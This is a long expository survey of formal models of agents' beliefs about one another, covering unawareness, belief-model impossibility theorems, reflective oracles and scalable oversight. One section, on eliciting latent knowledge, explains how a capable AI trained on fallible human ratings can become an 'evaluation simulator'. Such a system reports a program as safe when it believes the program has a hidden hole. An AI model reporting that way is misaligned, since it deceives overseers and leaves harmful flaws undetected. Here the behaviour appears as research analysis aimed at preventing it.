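Gurney and Marsella say that Bayesian theory of mind generally takes beliefs as inputs. This is less true of the 2017 model, which derives beliefs from what the agent saw and previously believed. Gurney and Marsella's actual addition is testimony and trust, which a Bayesian model could include as further evidence.

The observer generates candidate graphs one at a time and gives each a score f between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the behaviour. After ℓ candidates, the confidence in Gurney and Marsella's reference program is

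C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ... (1 − f_ℓ)

The observer accepts the best candidate once C passes a threshold. But three poor candidates that score 0.4 each give C = 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78, so with a threshold of 0.75 the observer would accept one of them. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that C measures whether the behaviour makes sense at all, not whether the chosen candidate is right. They have not tested any of this on people, and their program shows only that the definitions are consistent and that a computer can run them.

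Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, approach the inference from the side of the agent being watched. The agent keeps an estimate of the observer's model of it. This estimate is a copy of the agent's own Bayesian network with different probabilities. The agent then prefers actions that would lead the observer to the right conclusion, by adding a bonus to the ordinary value of each action:

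value of a + α · log(the observer's probability for the agent's true policy after seeing a)

Persiani and Hellström tested parts of this in two earlier papers. In a user study, people guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it announced the most informative steps of its plan first than when it announced the steps in order or in reverse. In simulated tunnels with coloured patches, an agent with a favourite colour learned to avoid the other colours. Raising α from 0 to 5 increased its legibility score from 0.30 to 0.51 but lowered its rate of getting through without hitting an obstacle from 0.99 to 0.87. The simulations don't show whether a person would have understood the agent better, since a real observer's model may not resemble the agent's. There are only a few illustrative results for a further use, in which the agent explains itself by highlighting parts of the scene.

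Ann's lunch shows a risk in this approach. Suppose she loves curry, knows that the van is away, and wants Bob to know her taste. The detour's reward is 4 lower than that of stopping, but it leads Bob to assign curry a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.34. If α is above about 3.9, she walks round the corner even though she knows the van isn't there. Bob, who assumes that she isn't performing for him, gets her taste right but wrongly concludes, with the same confidence, that she expected to find the van. If she also wanted him to understand her belief, stopping for noodles would be better.

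## When the two agents do not share the same variables

In the original coin story, Ann is certain that the coin doesn't show tails. She is mistaken, but she knows what tails is and could answer if Bob asked her about it. Now suppose the coin is a forgery and Bob knows this, but the idea of forging a coin has never occurred to Ann. She has no opinion about whether the coin is genuine, and she doesn't know that she lacks one. Economists call this *unawareness*.

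Most of the formalisms covered so far give both agents beliefs about the same set of basic facts. Even in Guarino and Ziegler's misaligned state spaces, Ann and Bob disagree about the weather but both have the concept of rain. A credence of zero is still an opinion, so it can't represent an agent's lack of a concept.

### Why a single state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe a Kripke structure with sets. An *event* is a set of states, and an agent knows an event E at a state if all the agent's arrows from that state lead to states in E. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E, ¬E is the set of states outside E, and Ω is the set of all states.

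*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of somebody who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway. He doesn't know that they forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he *knows* he doesn't know. Unawareness therefore conflicts with negative introspection, the principle that an agent who doesn't know something knows that he doesn't know it. Some economists tried to model unawareness by dropping that principle.

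In a story that illustrates the problem, Dr Watson spends the night in a house where the dog would bark at a human intruder (state a) and the cat would howl at an intruding dog (state b). In state c nobody breaks in, and the house is silent. Sherlock Holmes would infer c from the silence, but Watson doesn't think to, so at c he considers all three states possible. He doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, since the state might be a, where he would know. He therefore seems to be unaware of human intruders. This happens only at c, so the event "Watson is unaware of human intruders" consists of c alone. But at every state Watson knows that he doesn't know c, which makes him aware of that event. This makes no sense, because nobody can consider the event without considering human intruders.

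Dekel and colleagues rule this out with three axioms. U(E) is the set of states where the agent is unaware of E:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An unaware agent doesn't know E and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

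In a Kripke structure, the agent also knows Ω at every state, because its arrows have nowhere else to lead. This property is called *necessitation*, and together with the axioms it gives

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection, the agent doesn't know U(E) at any state, so ¬K(U(E)) equals Ω. An unaware agent would therefore not know Ω. But necessitation requires the agent to know Ω at every state, so no agent is ever unaware of any event.

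In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) replies that an unaware agent's knowledge violates necessitation, so necessitation can't legitimately be used against the model. He proposes a revised version that permits unawareness. Any such revision has to deal with another result from Dekel and colleagues. If Ann is aware of heads, she should at least know "heads or not heads". That sentence is true at every state, so in a single state space, knowing it is the same as knowing Ω. But the first three steps of the proof, which don't use necessitation, show that an agent who is unaware of something doesn't know Ω. Therefore, at each state, Ann is aware of either everything or nothing.

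Harvey Lederman and Peter Fritz, in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), deny that the 1998 paper establishes its general claim. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard state spaces may be inadequate for one but can model the other two. The theorem still holds, but it is less clear that its axioms describe everything people mean by "unaware".

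### A state space for each vocabulary

The argument about "heads or not heads" depends on two assumptions that Dekel and colleagues identify. One is that what an agent knows about a fact depends only on the set of states where the fact is true. Fagin and Halpern had already dropped this assumption in a 1988 model. Their model attaches to each world a list of the sentences an agent is aware of, and the agent *explicitly* knows a sentence only if it is on the list and true at every accessible world. Ann can then know "heads or not heads" without knowing "forged or not forged", although both are true everywhere. The lists can also omit consequences of what she knows, which eases the problem of logical omniscience, but the modeller has to write the lists.

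The other assumption is that every state is a real possibility, rather than just part of someone's limited picture of the world. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) drop this assumption in *Interactive Unawareness*. They use several state spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. A *projection* from each richer space to each poorer one deletes the details that the poorer space can't express. The spaces must form a complete lattice, so for any collection of them there is a poorest space that can express everything they can, and a richest space whose details they can all express.

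The example of Ann and the forged coin needs only two spaces. The upper space has four states, each specifying which side is up and whether the coin is genuine. The lower space has two states, "heads" and "tails", and the projection maps both (heads, forged) and (heads, genuine) to "heads". Suppose that Ann and Bob have both seen the coin and that Bob can recognise a forgery.

| State | What Ann considers possible | What Bob considers possible |
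|---|---|---|
| (heads, forged) | heads | (heads, forged) |
| (heads, genuine) | heads | (heads, genuine) |
| (tails, forged) | tails | (tails, forged) |
| (tails, genuine) | tails | (tails, genuine) |
| heads | heads | heads |
| tails | tails | tails |

An event now includes every richer description of the same fact, so "the coin shows heads" contains "heads" and both upper states with heads. "Forged" contains two upper states, and its negation contains the other two. The lower states are in neither. Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness as not knowing an event and not knowing that one doesn't know it. To find out what Bob knows about Ann when the coin is a forgery showing heads:

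1. Ann's arrows never lead to a state where the coin is forged, so she never knows "forged". The event "Ann doesn't know that the coin is forged" consists of all four upper states, since the lower ones can't express it.
2. Her arrows never lead to the upper space at all, so she doesn't know this event either. She is unaware of the forgery at all four upper states.
3. Bob's arrow from (heads, forged) leads back to (heads, forged), so he knows that she is unaware of it.

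Ann's own model starts from the lower state "heads". From there, Bob's arrow leads back to "heads", so she knows that he knows which side is up, but the Bob in her model has no opinion about forgeries. If the real Bob were unsure whether Ann had heard of forgeries, the modeller would add more upper states that differ only in her awareness of them.

All three axioms hold in this structure, and the impossibility proof fails at its last step. The negation of an impossible event about forgery is now the upper space, not the whole collection of states. Ann doesn't know the upper space, because her arrows lead outside it. She does know the event "heads or tails", which contains all six states.

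Such a structure can also explain trades that Milgrom and Stokey's theorem rules out. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm knows that it may face a lawsuit but has never considered a possible innovation, while a buyer has considered the innovation but not the lawsuit. Suppose the firm is worth 100, less 20 with the lawsuit and plus 20 with the innovation. The owner thinks it is worth 80 or 100, the buyer thinks it is worth 100 or 120, and both agree to a price of 100. In the owner's model, the buyer has thought of neither event and values the firm at exactly 100, so he learns nothing from her agreement. The buyer reasons the same way about his.

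These agents are still highly idealised. Everything they know is true, so the models can't represent Ann when she is wrong about which side is up. The agents also know every consequence of their knowledge that their vocabulary can express. *Unawareness of Theorems* relaxes this second assumption by using multiple state spaces to model agents who make numerical mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem.

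### Translating between two sets of features

In a lattice, every agent's vocabulary is made by deleting parts of one rich description. But two people may divide up the same situation differently, so that neither vocabulary can be made by deleting parts of the other. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation between such vocabularies in a practical setting. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour, and a rating depends on what the human *believes* the system did. They describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew about the mistake, they could credit the good rating to grasping.

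The human in this model describes behaviour with a list of *features*, each present to some degree. λ(ξ) lists the true strengths of the features in behaviour ξ, and ε(o) lists the strengths that the human believes are present after observing o. R gives the weight that the human puts on each feature. The value of the behaviour to the human and the rating that the human gives are then

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ  and  G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ

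A belief in this model is a list of strengths and needn't come from a probability distribution. The model doesn't require logical omniscience, so the human can see everything and still be wrong, for example about whether a proof is correct.

In a smaller version of one of their examples, a reviewer rates computer programs on two features, whether they work (weight 3) and whether they have a security hole (weight −5).

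| Program | True features (works, hole) | Features she believes | Her rating | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden hole | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Obvious hole | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 |

Developers who take the ratings at face value will reward hidden holes. Suppose they instead know what she believes about each program, but not her weights. From the first two ratings, they can infer that working has a weight of 3, but nothing about the weight of a hole, which could even be positive. The third rating, −2, is the sum of the two weights, so a hole must have a weight of −5. They can then give the program with the hidden hole its correct value of −2, although she rated it 3.

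Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the value of all possible behaviour. This holds whenever the true features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists the human has believed at some point. In the example, the reviewer believed the third program had the features (1, 1), which are the true features of the second.

Developers won't usually know which features a reviewer has in mind. They can still succeed with a different model if it *covers* hers, meaning that for any weights she might have, some weights in their model give every behaviour the same value and every observation the same rating as hers do. Lang and Forré prove that if the covering model is also complete, the developers will recover the right values without learning her features.

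Coverage is closely related to translation. Say the developers distinguish two kinds of hole, memory faults (m) and injection flaws (i). The reviewer's features follow from theirs by the linear map

Ψ(w, m, i) = (w, m + i)

where w records whether the program works. The map has to convert the true features correctly, and it also has to convert the developers' account of what she noticed into what she actually believes. If it does both, her weights (3, −5) become (3, −5, −5) in their model, and all values and ratings agree. Lang and Forré's theorem says that a linear translation of this kind guarantees coverage, and that the converse holds if her weights could be any numbers. (As printed, the theorem omits a necessary condition, that the developers' model must allow the translated weights.)

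The map doesn't work in the other direction. If the developers' only feature is "hole", they can't represent a reviewer who hates injection flaws but tolerates memory faults. Linearity is also a restriction. If the reviewer cares only about whether there is *any* hole, a program with one of each kind has m + i = 2, but she counts 1, so the developers would need another feature to mark programs with both.

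An agent with a finer vocabulary needs more evidence. If the reviewer only ever notices memory faults, her own model is complete, but the weight of injection flaws in the developers' model remains undetermined. The developers can determine it by assuming that both kinds of flaw have the same weight. Lang and Forré use a similar assumption in an example where an evaluator watches from below as a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator can't tell the upper row from the lower one. The ratings determine the values if the developers assume that mirror-image situations are equally good, but not if they allow the values to differ.

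As a preliminary proposal for practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a large AI model. They are optimistic because *sparse autoencoders* map the internal states of language models linearly to concepts that people can interpret. The developers would still have to find out what each reviewer overlooks.

### Asking the system what it knows

The developers could ask the AI system whether a program has a hole instead of working out what the reviewer missed. The difficulty is training a capable system to report honestly what it believes, including about things the questioner can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. Statisticians know how to reward forecasters so that they do best on average by being honest, but their methods require somebody to see the outcome eventually.

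In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use single-agent influence diagrams to state the problem. Suppose an engineer trains a system to label programs as safe or unsafe. Y is whether the program is really safe, D is the system's answer, and E is the engineer's verdict. The system gets a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Y is *latent* for the engineer if she can't observe it directly, in which case the reward can't depend on it directly either.

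One diagram, M*, describes the real situation, and another, Mᴬ, describes the system's beliefs about it. The definitions are:

- An *agent* is a function that gives a policy for every distribution of circumstances it might face. It is *robustly capable* if all these policies are optimal.
- An answer about Y is *truthful* if it gives the real value of Y.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value of Y that is most probable according to Mᴬ, given what the system observes.

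A football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore a correct offside call. His decision is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem sufficient to make such an agent honest.

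But the engineer rewards answers that *she* thinks are true. Suppose the system recognises a subtle kind of hole that she misses 80 per cent of the time. When the system finds one, "unsafe" earns 0.2 on average and "safe" earns 0.8, so its best policy is to answer "safe", which it believes is false. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it reports what the evaluator would conclude. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm, since a true answer still earns 0.9 on average if the engineer gets one label in ten wrong at random.

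Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It also assumes that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, that the evaluator would make mistakes in some circumstances outside training, and that the training procedure is *indifferent* between all agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, the procedure may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

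The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. While the evaluator is always right, the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all circumstances is also robustly capable in training by the standard of the first, so an indifferent procedure may produce it. When this agent later encounters a hole that the engineer would overlook, it answers "safe".

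The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because it rules out only a guarantee of honesty, not honesty itself. It also doesn't give a probability that training will produce a simulator. The result depends mostly on the premise of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define by what the procedure may produce "for all the developers know". A training method that looks only at behaviour might still tend to produce honest agents, perhaps because they are simpler, and developers who knew this would no longer count it as indifferent. But they would need evidence about how training works, because they can't tell honest agents from simulators by their answers in training.

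The result also does not rule out methods that give feedback on a system's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching. Developers would then need a justified way of reading beliefs from those states, which is difficult because the observer is free to choose the interpretation map. In Lang and Forré's notation, an honest system reports its best estimate of λ, while an evaluation simulator reports ε. Developers who already knew where the two differ could correct for the evaluator's mistakes, but they would then already know much of what they wanted to ask the system.

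All of this assumes that the system and its questioners use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues assume this so that the system always has a belief for an honest answer to report. They leave differences in vocabulary to future work, perhaps using the incomplete-information diagrams of Foxabbott and colleagues. Ann's model has no variable for whether the coin is a forgery, so if Bob asks her about it, no answer is honest by their definition. His question would also make her aware of forgeries. She would then move to the upper space in the lattice, but the projections don't determine what probability she should give to the coin being forged.

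## Limits from self-reference and from capacity

Ann could represent the forgery if she had a richer vocabulary. Other gaps remain however rich her vocabulary is, because the agent she is modelling may also be modelling her, or be more capable than she is.

### Two agents that predict each other

In the game of *matching pennies*, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if their choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose that neither of them ever acts at random, that each predicts the other's choice perfectly, and that each then makes the winning reply. If a is Ann's choice and b is Bob's,

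a = b  and  b = the opposite of a

Together these make a its own opposite, which is impossible.

The argument doesn't use worlds, types or diagrams, so changing the notation doesn't avoid it. One of the players must predict wrongly, fail to reach a prediction, fail to act on it, or choose at random. If each tries to predict by running a copy of the other's program, neither reaches a prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this regress, in which Ann simulates Bob simulating Ann, and so on without end. Interactive POMDPs avoid the regress by making every modelled agent shallower than its modeller.

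Perfect mutual prediction is possible in some other games. If both players wanted to match, the two equations would be a = b and b = a, and any matching pair of choices would satisfy them.

### The Brandenburger-Keisler theorem

Beliefs can produce a similar contradiction even if nobody has to choose an action. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, start from this sentence:

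> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An *assumption* here is an agent's strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- **Suppose she does.** She thinks Bob assumes exactly this about her, so in her view his assumption is right. Then she doesn't believe that it is wrong.
- **Suppose she doesn't.** She thinks Bob attributes to her a belief that she lacks, so in her view his assumption is wrong. Then she does believe that it is wrong.

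Both answers lead to a contradiction, so this combination of beliefs is impossible.

The informal argument relies on Ann's knowledge of her own beliefs, but the formal proof needs only beliefs about the other agent. A *belief model* has a set of states for Ann and a set for Bob. In each state, an agent considers some non-empty set of the other's states possible. The agent *believes* any set that contains all of those states, and *assumes* only the set of exactly those states.

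Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that every state of Bob's that x considers possible rules x out. Being in D is the formal counterpart of believing that Bob's assumption is wrong. Now suppose that some state x of Ann's believes that Bob assumes D:

- If x is in D, take any state y of Bob's that x considers possible. Since y assumes D, it considers x possible. But x is in D, so y rules x out.
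- If x isn't in D, then x considers possible some y that considers x possible. But y considers only members of D possible, so x is in D after all.

Brandenburger and Keisler compare this with Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) ask whether other arguments of this kind also have multi-agent versions.

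Bob may assume D in some states, even though Ann can't believe that he does. This resembles G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it", which can be true although the speaker can't coherently believe it. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) finds that the two cases share a form in a generalised sense, but traces the impossibility in Ann's case to the Russell-style construction of D.

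A belief model is *complete* for a language if, whenever a statement about one agent is true in some state, some state of the other agent assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for its own *first-order language*, which can express "and", "not", "every", "some" and what each agent considers possible. In every model, at least one of a few fairly simple statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing" or "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", is true in some state but is not assumed by any state of the other agent.

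For finite models, counting alone shows that some sets of states are never assumed. If Bob has two states, they form three non-empty sets, so Ann needs three states to assume them all. Her three states form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs seven states, and then Ann needs 127. An infinite model has enough states for every statement in a countable language, so proving the theorem there requires the argument about D.

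The result also depends on how much the model has to contain. If agents only have to be able to *believe* each statement, complete models exist, because an agent who is certain of one particular state believes everything that is true there. One agent can also have every possible assumption about the other if the other's assumptions are limited. Complete models also exist for a language without "not". Agents in those models can express the negation of D but not D itself.

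Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that agents who can use the modeller's language can think about some statements that they cannot assume. This matters most to theorists who derive predictions about games from assumptions about the players' rationality, because some of those derivations require a complete model. It matters much less to a player who has no reason to think about D.

### Why probability has a universal structure and knowledge doesn't

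The universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, but it is consistent with the theorem because its types are more restricted in what they can believe. We can compare the two by taking a type's assumption to be the smallest *closed* set to which it gives probability 1. (A closed set contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to.) Each non-empty closed set is then the assumption of some type, and no other set is. The theorem implies that D is not closed, so no type can assume it.

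Brandenburger and Keisler build complete models without probabilities in much the same way, and argue that the topological restrictions are what matter. They also cite Martin Meier's result that, for a broader kind of probability, a universal space exists if agents have beliefs only about a suitably restricted family of sets, but not if they must have a belief about every set.

Knowledge has no universal structure of this kind, and the electronic mail game shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose Clara knows that the forecast is good and that Ann's and Bob's computers have been exchanging messages, but doesn't know how many. She considers every finite number possible. An endless exchange would make the forecast common knowledge between Ann and Bob, and Clara may or may not consider that possible too.

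If Clara has probabilities, her beliefs at the finite levels determine how likely she thinks an endless exchange is. The probability of at least n further messages is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so an endless exchange has probability zero. If she has only a list of possibilities, her beliefs at the finite levels don't determine whether the list includes an endless exchange. Every statement of finite order that is true of the endless exchange is also true of a long enough finite one, so adding the endless exchange to her list changes nothing she knows at any finite level. It changes only whether she knows, at a level above all the finite ones, that the forecast isn't common knowledge.

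Other agents can then have different knowledge about Clara, which creates new differences at the next level. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998 that, for knowledge, new differences keep appearing however far beyond the finite levels the modeller goes, so no single structure can contain them all. Meier extended the result to Kripke structures in general. Aumann built a universal structure for knowledge in 1999, but it represents only what sentences of S5 can express. Those sentences are finite, so they can't distinguish Clara's two possible conditions.

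### Learning to predict another agent

An agent that can't predict another at first may still learn to. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with a probability distribution over the others' policies, updates it by conditioning on past play, and always plays a best response. If every player initially gives some positive probability to the policies the others actually follow (a *grain of truth*), they all eventually predict play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

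Ann can learn Bob's true policy even if she initially gives it a very small probability. Suppose she gives it a probability of one in a million, that it predicts each of his moves with certainty, and that all her other hypotheses give each move a probability of 1/2. Every round doubles the odds in favour of the true policy, so after 20 rounds its probability is about 0.51. If the true policy is missing from her hypotheses, she may never learn it. In fictitious play, for example, Ann assumes that Bob draws his moves from a fixed distribution. If he alternates between heads and tails, her estimate of the probability of heads settles at 1/2 and she never notices the pattern.

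The theorem also holds under the somewhat weaker condition that a player doesn't give probability zero to any set of histories that has a positive chance of occurring. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe this as agreement about which events are possible, and their analysis leads them to doubt the theorem's relevance. Learning can succeed even if the requirement isn't met, although *Fixed points in mortal population games* states that it fails. For example, the machine that counts heads and tails, interpreted as a Bayesian with a Beta distribution, gives probability zero to every exact bias, yet its predictions approach the coin's true bias.

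The requirement is harder to meet for all the players at once. Ann's best response to her beliefs about Bob has to be a policy that Bob considers possible, and vice versa. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

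The opening contradiction arises for very large classes of policies. Suppose Ann has a program that can learn to predict any policy that a computer could follow. Bob could run a copy and always do the opposite of what it predicts. A computer could follow Bob's policy, but Ann's program would mispredict it in every round. John Nachbar proved a related result in 1997 for a wide range of repeated games. Roughly, if the set of policies that players can learn to predict is varied enough, it doesn't contain the players' best responses.

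### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle*, introduced by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano in 2015, lets agents reason about each other without this contradiction. It is a hypothetical device that any program can query about whether a program T gives a certain output with probability above p. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its answer at random. Its answers are also less constrained if T might run forever. T may itself query the oracle, even about its own output.

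Suppose that Ann and Bob use the oracle to play matching pennies. Ann asks whether Bob plays heads with a probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is "yes" and tails if it is "no". Bob asks the same question about Ann and does the reverse. Let a and b now be their probabilities of playing heads:

- If b is above 1/2, Ann always plays heads, so Bob always plays tails and b is 0.
- If b is below 1/2, Ann always plays tails, so Bob always plays heads and b is 1.

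Both cases lead to a contradiction, so b must be 1/2, and a = 1/2 by the same reasoning. The oracle must therefore answer each player with the equivalent of a fair coin toss, which gives the Nash equilibrium of the game. Each player can know the other's policy exactly and still be unable to predict the other's next move.

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of policies contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. This includes every policy an ordinary computer could follow, even randomised ones. It also includes best responses for agents whose beliefs range over the whole class, provided their prior meets a mild computability condition. When two actions are equally good, the oracle's answer determines which one the agent takes. An agent can therefore give positive probability to others that reason just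 as it does.

They also prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program builds up a finite table of answers, checks the table for consistency as far as it can, and backtracks when it finds an error.

A grain of truth isn't always enough if the players don't know which game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads. The player who wants to match wins two thirds of the time, and the other wins one third. Both could do better, but each starts out almost certain that any change of behaviour would end all future reward. Neither experiments, so neither learns the truth, even though both gave it a positive probability.

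*Thompson sampling* provides the missing experiments. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and picks again. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents do this in any computable environment, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with a reflective oracle. The 2016 paper had claimed this but did not fully formulate or prove it. They construct a single policy that gives some weight to every policy in the class. If players expect the others to follow this mixture, and respond optimally, their play comes to approximate a Nash equilibrium of a known repeated game. The players needn't know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had required. The new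 paper also extends the oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number, and all its results remain limit-computable.

These theorems assume that all the players consult the same oracle. If Ann and Bob both want to match, one reflective oracle can make them both play heads and another can make them both play tails. The shared oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach, whereas Dekel and colleagues doubted that players could settle this by thought alone. Limit-computability also does not guarantee a useful answer in a reasonable time.

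### Modelling a more capable agent

Bob may also fail to predict Ann because she knows more than he does or reasons better. If Ann is the stronger chess player, Bob can't work out her every move, or he would be just as strong himself, but like the amateur described earlier, he can still predict that she will win. Abram Demski's essay *Vingean Agency* treats this combination of unpredictable actions and a predictable outcome as a distinct form of agency. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

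In Demski's version, Bob thinks that Ann knows everything he knows and possibly more. He expects her to achieve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. Suppose he knows that she has seen which of ten boxes contains a prize, but he hasn't seen it himself. He is certain that she will win the prize, but thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that she will open any particular box.

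Bob has little need to keep track of her beliefs separately. For any statement X,

Bob's expectation of Ann's credence in X = Bob's own credence in X

For example, he gives a probability of 0.1 to her being certain that the prize is in box 3, and 0.9 to her being certain that it isn't. The credence he expects her to have is therefore 0.1, the same as his own. If she reaches for box 3, he concludes that the prize is there.

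This model of Ann contains a goal and a minimum level of success, but it doesn't give her next action and can't represent a false belief. It also depends on Bob being right about her goal. If she wants to leave the prize for somebody else, he will be wrong about the outcome as well as the box. If Bob has to play matching pennies against her, she may foresee any choice he could reach by reasoning, so his safest policy is to toss a coin and hide the result.

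Demski notes that this kind of agency disappears if Bob understands Ann well enough to predict her actions in detail. Someone who knows how ants find food can predict their path, while someone who doesn't can predict only that they will reach the food. Between these extremes, each agent knows things the other doesn't.

A reader replied that any abstraction is unnecessary if someone can calculate the details. For example, the density of helium explains why a balloon rises, even though a calculation for every molecule would give the same answer. Demski worries that theories of expected utility usually describe an agent as if every choice it might make were already known, and so leave out the connection between agency and the observer's uncertainty. A physicist who ignored uncertainty would similarly struggle to explain entropy.

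Another exchange concerns a mediocre physicist, Bob, whose colleague has just invented general relativity. Bob knows that she believes time and space are relative, but he doesn't understand what this means, so he should keep using Newtonian physics even where it contradicts her beliefs. Demski answers that Bob can accept her statement as true without understanding it, and so still needs no separate record of her beliefs. But Demski concedes that if she starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard, Bob may need a special model just to predict what she will write.

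A further reply is that greater intelligence doesn't give an agent all the evidence that others have. Even an arbitrarily intelligent system should find it hard to infer some facts about the world without outside information. Bob should allow for the chance that Ann has inferred a fact from a clue he overlooked, but he shouldn't be confident that she has. Because he turned the coin over while she was out of the room, he should still expect her to believe that it shows heads, even if she reasons far better than he does.
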